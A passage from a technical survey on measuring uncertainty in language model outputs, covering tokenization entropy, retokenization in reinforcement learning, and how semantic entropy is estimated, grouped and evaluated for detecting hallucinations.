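One remedy is to convert the token model into a model over characters. *Transducing Language Models* (Snæbjarnarson, Kiegeland and colleagues, 2026) gives a general method for such conversions, including conversion to a model over words. The method requires the probability that a text begins with a given string. This is the sum of the probabilities of the shortest token sequences that cover the string, where the last token may run past the end of the string.

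For "ca" in the earlier example, these sequences are "cab", "ca", c + a and c + ab. Their probabilities add up to 0.2 + 0.05 + 0.015 + 0.005 = 0.27. The total for "cab" is 0.239, so after "ca", the probability that the next character is "b" is 0.239/0.27, or about 0.885.

The converted model gives every text the same probability as the original model but produces it one character at a time. Researchers can therefore estimate string entropy the way they estimate sequence entropy, using next-character entropies in place of next-token ones. Doing this exactly can take too much computation, because the number of covering sequences can grow exponentially with the length of the string. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues drop the unlikely sequences along the way and report good estimates with a fraction of the computation.

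The other remedy is to allow only canonical sequences, and Vieira and colleagues describe two ways to do this. The first is to generate complete responses and discard the non-canonical ones, which preserves the relative probabilities of the rest. If 35% of responses are canonical, this takes about three attempts per accepted response. The second needs less computation. At each step, the sampler blocks any token that would make the sequence non-canonical and rescales the probabilities of the others. This distorts the relative probabilities of the canonical sequences somewhat, because it redirects responses that might have become non-canonical instead of discarding them. Vieira and colleagues prove that neither method can increase the KL divergence between the model and the true distribution of canonical token sequences.

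Chatzi and colleagues independently developed the step-by-step method and tested its effect on quality. They compared restricted and ordinary sampling from the point where an ordinary response had become non-canonical. Restricted sampling usually did about as well or slightly worse. On German translation, it lowered Llama's quality score from 0.72 to 0.70, and on German maths, Llama's accuracy was 37% with either method.

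Restriction reduces the entropy of tokenization to zero, but it also changes the distribution over texts. In the Paris example, removing Par + is and rescaling lowers the probability of the string "Paris" from 0.4 to 0.388. Sequence entropy falls from 1.961 bits to 1.857, and string entropy rises from 1.846 bits to the same value. Chatzi and colleagues point out that, for this reason, a model's distribution over token sequences can move closer to that of the training data without its distribution over texts also moving closer.

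### When a trainer re-encodes the text

Multiple tokenizations can also cause problems in RLVR. Suppose the policy samples "T" and then "he", and the software passes only the text to the trainer. The trainer encodes the text again as the single token "The" and adjusts the probability of a token that the policy never sampled, although the text and the reward are the same.

Dong and Qin got their ratio of 0.556 by splitting one random token in each rollout. The ratio was 0.715 when they split the earliest token that could be split, and 0.433 when they split the latest.

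The same text with the same reward can teach a model different things depending on how the text is split into tokens. Dong and Qin explain this with a model that stores its probabilities in tables and can write four strings: aa, ab, ba and bb. Suppose it samples "ab" and gets a reward. If each string is one token, the update lowers the scores of the other three in proportion to their probabilities. With probabilities of 0.1 for "ba" and 0.3 for "bb" and a step size of 1, the ratio of "ba" to "bb" grows by a factor of e^0.2, or about 1.22. If each character is a token, the ratio stays the same because the update doesn't change the probabilities of the characters that follow an initial "b".

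No reweighting of the update can fix this. Dong and Qin prove that whenever "ba" and "bb" have different probabilities, the two tokenizations agree only if the update does nothing. The proof covers separate tables but not neural networks, which share parameters between contexts. The evidence for networks is experimental, and all five training objectives that Dong and Qin tried left a substantial difference.

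To measure how often re-encoding changes tokens in practice, Dong and Qin sampled 2,048 rollouts from each of four models in three settings, decoded them and encoded them again. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, 4.1% of rollouts changed on GSM8K without a chat template and 5.2% with one. In every other case, at most 0.39% changed. The affected rollouts differed in only 2.6 tokens on average, and the changed tokens never exceeded 0.08% of the total. The experiment split tokens, but re-encoding mostly merged them. Of 274 altered stretches, 201 were merges and only 8 were splits. We can therefore infer little from the figure of 0.556 about how much re-encoding harms an actual training run.

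The training comparison has the same limitation. Models trained on the original tokens scored higher in 14 of 18 pairs, with an average lead of 1.6 percentage points across all pairs (95% interval −1.2 to 3.8). Dong and Qin's preregistered analysis gave a lead of 2.9 points (1.0 to 4.6), but it excluded two pairs in which the model trained on the original tokens scored below 10%. That exclusion rule favours the original tokens, and Dong and Qin put more weight on the full set. The runs split a tenth of all tokens, more than a hundred times the highest rate in the audit, and reused a fixed pool of rollouts instead of sampling new ones as the model changed.

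At realistic rates, the harm is unproven and probably small for maths problems in English. It is also easy to avoid, because the software can pass on the sampled tokens along with the text, as several recent training systems do.

### The size of the tokenization term

None of these papers reports the entropy of tokenization given wording, but the share of non-canonical outputs gives a rough ceiling. Call that share r, and suppose that a text has at most K non-canonical tokenizations with any real probability. Then

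H(Y | S) ≤ h(r) + r log₂ K,

where h(r) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability r. The h(r) part covers whether the output is canonical, and r log₂ K covers which alternative it is if it isn't. K is a guess. With K at 1,000, which seems generous for short outputs, the ceilings are:

| Outputs | Non-canonical share | Ceiling (bits per output) |
|---|---|---|
| English rephrasing, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.7% | 0.13 |
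| English maths with chat template, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 5.2% | 0.8 |
| German maths, Qwen2.5 7B | 29% | 3.8 |
| Turkish translation, Qwen2.5 7B | 44.4% | 5.4 |

A 200-token response that averages 0.3 bits per token has 60 bits of sequence entropy. In English maths, tokenization would account for at most about 1% of that, so sequence entropy closely approximates string entropy. But in a short Turkish translation, the source text leaves the model little freedom of wording, so a few bits of entropy from tokenization could be a noticeable part of the total.

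The term is less certain to stay small during reinforcement learning. It starts small because pre-training uses canonically tokenized text, but a checker that scores only the text gives every tokenization of an answer the same reward. If an update multiplied each sequence's probability by a factor that depended only on its reward, the tokenizations of a string would keep their relative shares. Real updates reinforce whichever tokenization the policy sampled, so the shares can drift. Dong and Qin audited the models before reinforcement learning, so the amount of drift is unknown.

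Some indirect evidence suggests that models become more tolerant of unusual tokenizations. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) gave checkpoints of the open model OLMo 2 7B the same prompts in canonical and non-canonical form. Over pre-training, the internal representations of the two forms moved closer together in every layer they examined except the last, though they never became identical. The experiment varied the tokenization of prompts, not sampled outputs. Still, if an unusual tokenization early in a response does little harm to the rest, the reward will do little to remove it.

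Of the methods here, only blocking non-canonical tokens during sampling guarantees a value of zero. A trainer who doesn't want to change sampling can still monitor drift by re-encoding each rollout and counting how many token sequences change.

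## How is entropy over meanings estimated?

To estimate semantic entropy, researchers sample several answers to the same question, group those that mean the same thing, and compute the entropy over the groups. The standard version comes from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024).

### From answers to groups

Farquhar and colleagues sample ten answers at a temperature of 1. A second language model then checks pairs of answers for entailment in both directions, and answers that entail each other are treated as equivalent and grouped together. One answer entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "It's Paris" and "Paris" entail each other, so they share a group. "Paris, which lies on the Seine" entails "Paris", but the reverse doesn't hold, so these answers go into different groups. The second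 model is given the question along with the answers, because "Paris" isn't a complete claim without it.

The algorithm groups answers greedily. The first answer starts a group. The algorithm compares each later answer with the first member of each existing group until it finds a match. An answer with no match starts a new group. Checking one member per group is enough if equivalence is transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Ten answers take 9 comparisons if they all mean the same and 45 if they all differ, and each comparison takes two entailment checks.

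### Counting answers or weighting them

The simpler estimator, discrete semantic entropy, takes each group's share of the answers as its probability. If ten answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1, the estimate is

0.7 × 0.515 + 0.2 × 2.322 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 1.157 bits,

where the second number in each product is the surprise of the group.

The other estimator weights each answer by the probability the model gave it. Farquhar and colleagues use a length-normalised probability, the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that long answers don't get weights close to zero. They add up the weights in each group and divide by the total weight. Suppose the seven answers in the largest group have weights of 0.8 each, the two in the next group 0.6 each, and the remaining answer 0.5. The groups then have weights of 5.6, 1.2 and 0.5, and the estimate falls to 0.987 bits.

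The two estimators can give very different results. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) asked a model ten times which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. It answered "Saudi Arabia" five times and named Russia, Iran, Kuwait, Qatar and Iraq once each. Counting the answers gives Saudi Arabia a probability of 0.5 and an entropy of 2.16 bits. Weighting each answer by its probability gives 0.888 and 0.75 bits. The weighted estimator counts the probability of "Saudi Arabia" twice, because a probable answer is sampled more often and each copy also gets a larger weight. Using each distinct answer's probability only once gives Saudi Arabia a probability of 0.614 and an entropy of 1.80 bits.

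Such gaps seem to be unusual. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) found that the two methods assign nearly the same probabilities to the groups on average, with a KL divergence almost always well below 0.01. They asked for full-sentence answers, whose length-normalised probabilities probably vary less than those of one- or two-word answers. Counting needs only the text of the answers, so it works with commercial models whose token probabilities aren't available.

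### The 2024 test

Farquhar and colleagues wanted to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, one model sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a similar wrong one. If an answer is arbitrary, new samples should often disagree with it, so semantic entropy should be high. The method can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

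"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" tested the method on five datasets, covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedical questions, real search queries and maths word problems. It used six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, which gave 30 task-model pairs. The entropy for each question was computed from ten sampled answers. Each model also gave one answer at a temperature of 0.1 as its best guess, which GPT-4 marked as correct or incorrect by comparing it with a reference answer.

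The main metric was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen incorrect answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three correct answers have entropies of 0, 0.5 and 1.2 bits, and two incorrect ones have 0.9 and 1.8 bits. The incorrect answer has higher entropy in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

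Averaged over the 30 pairs, the results were:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.698 |
| Entropy over token sequences | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.687 |

The entropy over token sequences used length-normalised probabilities, so it differs slightly from the sequence entropy defined earlier. Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes, and the discrete version did about as well as the weighted version.

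Longer texts need an extra step, because two paragraphs about the same person rarely make exactly the same claims. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies that GPT-4 had written of 21 people into 150 factual claims, 45 of them false. They had a model write questions that each claim would answer, sampled three new answers to each question, and averaged the entropies over the questions. The discrete version again had a higher AUROC than the alternatives they tried.

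### Results on newer models

Later comparisons are mixed. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.884 for semantic entropy on trivia questions with Llama 3.2 3B, against 0.664 for the surprise of a single response. The advantage was smaller on a biomedical dataset (0.737 against 0.656) and disappeared on a set of medical questions (0.688 against 0.690).

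Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 ways of detecting errors on 17 datasets, with five samples per question for the methods that need several. On question answering, semantic entropy did worse than two simpler measures for all four models:

| Model | Semantic entropy | Length-normalised sequence entropy | Surprise per token of one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.625 | 0.661 | 0.760 |
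| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.660 | 0.697 | 0.712 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.590 | 0.647 | 0.666 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.587 | 0.625 | 0.672 |

McCabe and colleagues also found that grouping by meaning didn't help. They ranked eleven methods on three datasets and five models. Entropy over token sequences came third or fourth, while both standard estimators of semantic entropy came between seventh and eleventh. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) reports that, with Mistral 7B, semantic and length-normalised entropy scored within 0.03 of each other on seven of eight datasets. On the eighth, the maths dataset GSM8K, semantic entropy scored 0.525 and length-normalised entropy 0.668.

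Using only five samples can't explain the low scores in the benchmark by Li and colleagues. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) also used five samples with Llama 3.2 3B, and discrete semantic entropy scored 0.775 on trivia and 0.860 on SVAMP, a set of maths word problems. For the same model, Li and colleagues report an average of 0.516 over SVAMP and GSM8K.

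The length of the answers is a more likely cause. Ciosek and colleagues followed the 2024 set-up, which asks for brief answers, while Li and colleagues had the models write out their reasoning for maths problems. Two chains of reasoning rarely entail each other, even when they reach the same result. If nearly every answer ends up in its own group, every question gets nearly the same entropy, and the measure can't separate right answers from wrong ones. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) reports that newer models in general have the same problem because they tend to write longer responses.

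Scores also depend heavily on the questions. For Llama 3.2 1B, *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports 0.769 on one benchmark and 0.540 on another, where the model got almost everything wrong. On a benchmark in *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone scored 0.595, and a detector that combined it with 30 other features scored 0.825. Most models in these comparisons have 14 billion parameters or fewer, so it is unclear how well the method works on the strongest current models. The 2024 result seems to hold for short factual answers, but I don't expect it to carry over to other kinds of output without changes to the grouping.

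### Why a few samples give too low a value

AUROC depends only on how a method ranks the answers, so an estimator can score well even if its values in bits are wrong, as they usually are with few samples. For example, if a model gives two answers with different meanings, each with probability one half, its semantic entropy is 1 bit. An estimate from two samples is 0 bits if they agree and 1 bit if they differ. Each happens half the time, so the average estimate is 0.5 bits.

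Rare meanings cause much of the shortfall, because a small sample often misses them. McCabe and colleagues consider a distribution in which each meaning's probability is inversely proportional to its rank. With five meanings, the rarest has a probability of about 0.088, and a sample of ten answers misses it 40% of the time. An estimate based on counting ten answers also can't exceed log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, however many meanings there are. Weighting answers by their probability doesn't solve the problem, because unsampled answers get no weight.

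Ecologists have a similar problem when they use a small sample to estimate how many species live in a forest. If f₁ of n observations are of species seen exactly once, the Good-Turing method estimates that the species seen so far make up 1 − f₁/n of the population. In the example with groups of 7, 2 and 1, one of the ten answers has a meaning that appears only once. The meanings seen so far therefore have an estimated combined probability, or coverage, of 0.9, which leaves about 0.1 for meanings that haven't appeared yet.

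The Chao-Shen estimator uses this coverage to correct the entropy. It first multiplies each group's share by 0.9, which gives 0.63, 0.18 and 0.09 and leaves a probability of 0.1 for unseen meanings. It then divides each term of the entropy sum by the probability that a meaning with that adjusted share would appear in the sample. A meaning with probability 0.09 appears in 61% of samples of ten, so its term is multiplied by 1/0.61 = 1.64 to make up for similar meanings that the sample missed. The term for the largest group barely changes, because a meaning with probability 0.63 is almost certain to appear. The correction raises the entropy estimate from 1.157 to 1.448 bits.

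The method fails if every answer has a different meaning, because the estimated coverage is then zero. McCabe and colleagues therefore built a hybrid that uses the larger of two estimates of the total number of meanings. The first is the number of groups divided by the coverage, which is 3/0.9 = 3.33 in the example. The second comes from the entailment probabilities between all pairs of answers, and equals the number of groups when the groups are perfectly separate. If every answer has a different meaning, the hybrid uses only the second estimate. It then derives the coverage from the estimate it used.

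The test of the corrections used ten answers per question from five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, on four datasets. A weighted estimate from 100 answers stood in for the true value. The Chao-Shen correction lowered the mean squared error of the discrete estimator by 11% to 46%, depending on the model and dataset, and the hybrid lowered it by 31% to 64%. The 100-answer estimate is somewhat too low if a question has many rare meanings, but new answers were adding little information well before the hundredth.

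Both corrections can overshoot when a very rare meaning appears early. On three questions, the hybrid estimate was about ten times the reference. Grouping mistakes can also raise the estimate, because when the entailment model misses a paraphrase, it creates an extra group. So a raw estimate from ten answers isn't always too low, even though the counting step tends to lower it.

The number of meanings may be more useful than their entropy for detecting errors. McCabe and colleagues ranked the hybrid estimate of the number of meanings between first and fourth, and the hybrid estimate of entropy fourth or fifth.

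### Estimating with fewer samples

Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much compute as generating one. Ciosek and colleagues reduce the number of answers needed with a Bayesian estimator, which starts from a prior belief about the distribution over meanings and updates it with each answer. Their prior is a Dirichlet distribution, which in effect adds α imaginary answers to the count for each possible meaning. The estimate is the average entropy over all possible distributions, weighted by their probability under the updated belief.

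With α = 1 and groups of 7, 2 and 1, the entropy estimate is 1.23 bits if there are three possible meanings and 1.69 bits if there are five. The number of possible meanings isn't known in advance, so Ciosek and colleagues use 200 training questions to estimate how often each number occurs, then average over the numbers that fit the answers so far.

Sequence probabilities can also serve as lower bounds on the probabilities of meanings, rather than as weights. A meaning's probability is at least the sum of the probabilities of the distinct sampled answers that express it. If a model gives a single answer with probability 0.95, and the possible answers have at most five meanings, the semantic entropy can't exceed 0.39 bits. One sample can therefore be informative without any entailment checks.

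The updated belief also has a variance, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. The algorithm keeps sampling until the variance is small enough, so easy questions get fewer samples than hard ones. On average, Ciosek and colleagues needed 59% as many samples as the standard method to reach the same AUROC. The benefit is largest when there are few samples. For Llama 3.2 3B on trivia questions, the Bayesian estimator had an AUROC of 0.768 with two samples per question, compared with 0.699 for counting. With five samples, the Bayesian estimator reached 0.792 and counting reached 0.775.

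### Predicting semantic entropy from hidden states

A trained probe avoids repeated sampling. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers on a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the model computes internally at each token. For each training question, they sampled ten answers, computed the discrete semantic entropy and labelled it high or low. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the label from the hidden state at one token. Training the probe doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so any suitable set of questions will do.

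The probes distinguished high from low semantic entropy with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95 in the better layers. They also worked, slightly less well, at the last token of the question, before the model had started its answer. To check that the probes weren't just detecting the type of question, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's predictions fell too, although its training data had no such passages.

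Kossen and colleagues also used the probes to predict whether answers were wrong. On the datasets used to train them, the probes did about as well as probes trained directly on whether answers were correct. On new datasets, they did better by 2 to 10 percentage points on average, depending on the model and the length of the answers. Semantic entropy computed from ten samples still predicted wrong answers better than the probes did.

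Later results differ on the size of that gap. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* reports 0.723 for a probe on trivia questions with Llama 3.2 3B, far below the 0.884 for sampling. But in the benchmark by Li and colleagues, the probe beat sampled semantic entropy on question answering for three of the four models, with 0.810 against 0.625 for Llama 3.1 8B. A probe may detect errors better than the quantity it was trained to predict because it averages out noise in the samples or uses other signs of error in the hidden states, so good error detection doesn't show that it measures semantic entropy accurately.

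### Replacing groups with degrees of similarity

Hard groups treat all differences in meaning as equal. Answers split evenly between "early March" and "mid-March" get the same entropy as answers split evenly between "March" and "October". *Kernel Language Entropy* (2024) instead uses a table of similarities between answers, with entries ranging from 0 for unrelated meanings to 1 for identical ones. If the table is a valid kernel, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues, dividing it by the number of answers gives a matrix whose eigenvalues are non-negative and add up to 1. The von Neumann entropy is the Shannon entropy of those eigenvalues.

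For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The entropy is 1 bit when s is 0, 0.469 bits when s is 0.8, and zero when s is 1. Hard groups are the special case where similarity is 1 within each group and 0 between groups. Ten answers in groups of 7, 2 and 1 then give eigenvalues of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and seven zeros, so the entropy is again 1.157 bits.

*Kernel Language Entropy* builds the table from a graph that links answers according to entailment, and a setting controls how far similarity spreads along the links. The method shared the top places in the ranking by McCabe and colleagues. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) applies the same entropy to candidate tokens within a single claim, and links tokens that don't contradict each other. The entropy is close to zero if all the tokens are linked and highest if none are.

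The estimated entropy depends on how the researcher defines similarity. One common choice is exp(−γd²), where d is the distance between numerical representations of two answers. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) sets γ to 1, and notes that earlier experiments used 100. For two answers with d² = 0.2, the entropy is 0.44 bits with γ = 1 and almost exactly 1 bit with γ = 100. Estimates that use different similarity functions are therefore not comparable. Estimates from few samples are also biased.

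*Beyond Semantic Entropy* proposes semantic nearest neighbor entropy, which doesn't need eigenvalues. For each answer i, it adds up a function of the similarity to every answer in the sample, takes the logarithm, and averages over the n answers with a minus sign:

−(1/n) Σᵢ log Σⱼ exp(f(i, j)/τ).

Here f is the similarity and τ sets how sharply the score responds to it. The formula would give discrete semantic entropy if each answer in the same group as i added 1/n to the inner sum and every other answer added 0, because the sum would then be the group's share of the sample. The recommended version instead measures similarity by word overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, with τ = 1. Ten identical answers then score −3.30, and ten answers with no words in common score −2.46. These scores can rank questions by uncertainty, but they are not entropies in bits or nats.

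## When do two outputs count as having the same meaning?

A language model assigns probabilities to token sequences, but the researcher chooses the rule that groups them by meaning. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, treat this rule as defined outside the model. Different rules can give different entropies for the same model and question, so semantic entropy is a family of measures, one for each rule.

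The right rule for grouping outputs by meaning depends on what the entropy is for. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) has a language model group answers while ignoring expressions of doubt, so "I guess Paris is the capital of France" is grouped with "Paris is the capital city of France". That makes sense for someone who wants to know which city the model will name, but someone studying how often the model hedges would need to put the two answers in separate groups.

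*Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical questions, argues that open-ended answers can have several valid groupings, depending on the level of abstraction, and that semantic entropy needs only a reasonable one. Its instructions are to group answers that recommend the same drug or drug class and to separate answers that recommend different drugs or classes. These instructions conflict for ibuprofen and naproxen, which are different drugs in the same class. A loose rule may be good enough for ranking questions by uncertainty, but an entropy value in bits means little to a reader who doesn't know how the answers were grouped.

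### Finer rules never lower the entropy

One rule is finer than another if each of its classes lies inside a single class of the other. Let F be the meaning class under the finer rule and C the class under the coarser one. F determines C, just as a string determines its meaning, so the earlier identity takes the same form here:

H(F) = H(C) + H(F | C).

A finer rule therefore never lowers the entropy. Suppose a television service launched on 1 October 1998, and a user asks a model for the date. The model answers "1 October 1998" with probability 0.4, "October 1, 1998" with 0.2, "1998" with 0.3, and "1999" and "2001" with 0.05 each. Four rules, from finest to coarsest, give:

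| Two answers are equivalent if | Class probabilities | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| they have the same wording | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.946 |
| each entails the other | 0.6, 0.3, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.395 |
| they give the same year | 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.569 |
| both are correct or both are incorrect | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.469 |

The top row is string entropy. The bottom row, where "1998" counts as correct, cannot exceed 1 bit because it has only two classes. It also depends only on accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time and one that is wrong 90% of the time both get 0.469 bits.

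For some pairs of rules, neither is finer than the other. Suppose a model always solves an equation correctly, by factoring half the time, with the quadratic formula 30% of the time and by completing the square 20% of the time. Grouping the solutions by final answer gives an entropy of 0 bits, and grouping them by method gives 1.485 bits. Grouping by method still isn't finer in general, because an arithmetic slip can make the same method produce two different answers. The final answer is the natural choice for judging whether a result is uncertain. The method matters more to trainers who want a model to keep a variety of solution strategies. Two-way entailment between full solutions is a poor substitute for either rule, because it can separate solutions that differ only in minor steps.

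### Dates and biographies

Two-way entailment separates "1998" from "1 October 1998", because the full date entails the year but not the reverse. When Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 70B when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some sampled answers gave the full date and others only the year. The algorithm put these in different groups, and semantic entropy wrongly flagged a likely confabulation, while entropy over token sequences did not. Farquhar and colleagues think the difference is probably irrelevant to this question, but note that it would matter in some contexts.

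Biographies are harder to group by meaning because they make many claims. Suppose a model is certain of five unrelated facts about a person and states them in random order. There are 120 possible texts, with an entropy of 6.9 bits. All of them entail one another, so a perfect judge would put them in one group and the semantic entropy would be zero. Suppose instead that the model is certain of ten facts and states five of them at random. There are 252 possible selections, and no two entail each other. The semantic entropy is 8.0 bits, even though the model is certain of every fact.

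Regenerating one sentence at a time doesn't solve the problem, because one version of the sentence may cover the person's family and another their profession. Farquhar and colleagues' method of asking about single claims avoids this, because a question such as "Where was she born?" fixes the topic. In the example with ten facts, the answers to each question would have zero entropy. The average entropy across questions isn't the entropy of the whole biography, because it leaves out uncertainty about which facts to include, but that uncertainty has little to do with whether the facts are true.

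### Programs

Two programs are functionally equivalent if they produce the same output for every valid input. No algorithm can decide this for all pairs of programs, so any practical method is an approximation. *Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compared two approximations on 1,711 problems in Python, Java and the database language SQL. Five models from OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 families each produced one main answer and ten further samples per problem. One method grouped the answers using a standard entailment model trained on ordinary language, and the other used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether two programs would behave the same way.

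The entailment model put every answer in a single group for more than 80% of the Python and SQL problems. Semantic entropy is then zero whether the code is right or wrong. Grouping by judged behaviour gave a more useful spread of values, and the resulting measure, functional entropy, was much better at detecting incorrect code. The ranges of AUROC across the five models were:

| Language | Grouping by entailment | Grouping by judged behaviour |
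|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.50–0.53, and 0.74 for one model | 0.83–0.86 |
| Java | 0.48–0.56 | 0.63–0.70 |
| SQL | 0.47–0.58 | 0.67–0.84 |

For Java, a measure of how similar the programs' text and structure were did about as well as functional entropy, at 0.66 to 0.69.

The judge never ran the programs, so Bouchard and colleagues checked some of its decisions by running Python answers from two of the models on test inputs. In 96% of groups with two or more members, all the members gave identical outputs. The judge was more likely to separate programs that belonged together than to group programs that didn't. Among programs with identical outputs, 10% of one model's and 18% of the other's fell outside the largest group for that output. Some of these may differ on inputs that the tests didn't cover. The rest are false splits, which make the model look more uncertain than it is.

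Entailment also works badly for function calls, the structured commands that a model sends to software tools. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.60 when outputs are grouped by entailment and 0.75 when they are grouped by identical text, though it tested only one model and one set of tasks. Requiring identical text is the strictest rule, and it probably works better here because function calls leave little room for paraphrase.

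### Overlapping groups and mistaken judges

An entropy calculation needs groups that don't overlap, so the rule for equivalence must be transitive. Logical entailment is transitive, but a model's judgements of it may not be. A model might accept each paraphrase in a chain as equivalent to the next, yet reject the first and last as equivalent.

Rules that tolerate missing detail can have the same problem. *Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) describes a rule for dates in which a missing month or day matches anything. This rule would group the BSkyB answers together, but it would also match "2000" with both "1 January 2000" and "2 February 2000", which don't match each other. Suppose a model gives each of these three answers once. The standard algorithm compares each new answer with the first member of each group. If "2000" comes first, the other two join it and the entropy is zero. If either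 full date comes first, the other full date starts a second group and the entropy is 0.918 bits.

Other ways of building the groups have their own drawbacks. In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), a claim joins a group if it matches any one member. With Chejarla's rule for dates, this could put the two full dates in the same group, linked by "2000". The study needs an extra step to break up large groups. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) takes the answers in order of probability and compares each one with the most probable member of each group. The result doesn't depend on the order of sampling, but the method still assumes that equivalence is transitive. It also produces a finer and a coarser grouping, from lower and upper estimates of the probability that two answers are equivalent. The entropies of the two groupings show roughly how much the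 uncertain judgements matter.

In practice, the order may not matter much. Bouchard and colleagues reshuffled the sampled answers ten times for sets of 100 problems, and the AUROC of functional entropy varied by 0.02 to 0.05. The share of samples that the judge labels equivalent to the main answer doesn't depend on order, yet its AUROC varied by 0.02 to 0.06. Much of the variation therefore seems to come from the judge, which can label the same pair differently each time.

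Mistaken judgements are a larger concern. McCabe and colleagues compared several grouping methods with a person's grouping of answers to 131 questions, each with more than one correct answer. They measured the share of answer pairs on which the method and the person agreed about whether the answers belonged together:

| Grouping method | Questions with several meanings | Questions with one meaning |
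|---|---|---|
| Entailment, judged by GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Entailment, judged by a small specialised model | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Distance between numerical representations, strict threshold | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Distance between numerical representations, loose threshold | 0.66 | 0.76 |

The columns refer to the meanings the person found in the model's answers. If the person found only one meaning, every disagreement is a false split, and even a few can distort the estimated entropy. For example, a method that separates one answer from nine others with the same meaning gets 9 of the 45 pairs wrong. Its agreement with the person is 0.80, and the estimated entropy is 0.469 bits instead of zero.

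### Consistent errors

A better judge can correct mistaken groups, but it can't expose the error when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. If the wording never changes, the entropy is zero under the finest rule and therefore under every other rule. If only the wording varies, any rule that ignores wording gives zero. Even a rule based on an answer key doesn't expose the error, because a model that is always wrong has the same entropy as one that is always right.

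Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Its AUROC was 0.58 for Qwen2 7B and between 0.55 and 0.60 across four models, only slightly better than chance. Cho and colleagues attribute this to the models asserting the misconceptions confidently, so that the spread of their outputs contains little information about whether they are right. All four models are small and old, and two are versions of GPT-2, so the figures may not apply to current models.

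Probes that read the same models' hidden states scored 0.80 to 0.94 on TruthfulQA. This comparison favours the probes, because they were trained on labelled TruthfulQA answers and tested on answers from the dataset instead of the models' own. Still, it suggests that a model's internal states can contain information about correctness that is missing from its outputs. Output-based measures can still work well on ordinary questions. Asking Qwen2 7B whether an answer was true gave an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95 on three other datasets.

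Confident errors also occur in long answers, where one false claim can lead to another. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured semantic entropy on unsupported claims by four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Claims that came straight after another unsupported claim had 28% to 34% lower entropy than those that began a run, and were nearly four times as common (10,900 against 2,858). A likely reason for the lower entropy is that the model treats the earlier claim as a premise, so new samples tend to agree on what follows from it.

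Low semantic entropy indicates confidence only if the probability that the model generates a meaning equals its degree of belief that the meaning is correct. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) makes this assumption explicit. Sampling settings alone can make these two quantities differ. For example, a temperature close to zero makes nearly any model's answers agree without giving the model more information.

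Samples from a second model can expose some consistent errors. If one model always names Sydney as the capital of Australia and another always names Canberra, each has an entropy of zero, but an equal mixture of their answers has an entropy of 1 bit. Chejarla tested this with eight models on six tasks. Replacing some of a model's samples with samples from another family raised the AUROC of semantic entropy by 1.7 to 4.0 percentage points. The pooled entropy partly measures disagreement between the models, so it is no longer the entropy of one model's output. It also stays low if both models share the same misconception.

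Farquhar and colleagues reply that semantic entropy is meant to detect only arbitrary errors. They exclude errors that come from false training data, systematic faults in the model's reasoning or the pursuit of a reward. In their view, these have different causes and need separate treatment. They also argue that arbitrary errors make up much of the total, because semantic entropy outperformed a trained classifier that could in principle detect other kinds too.

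The reply is fair, since TruthfulQA tests for the kind of error that the measure wasn't meant to catch. But the share of errors that are arbitrary depends on the model and the questions, and a user who sees only low entropy can't tell whether the model is right or consistently wrong.

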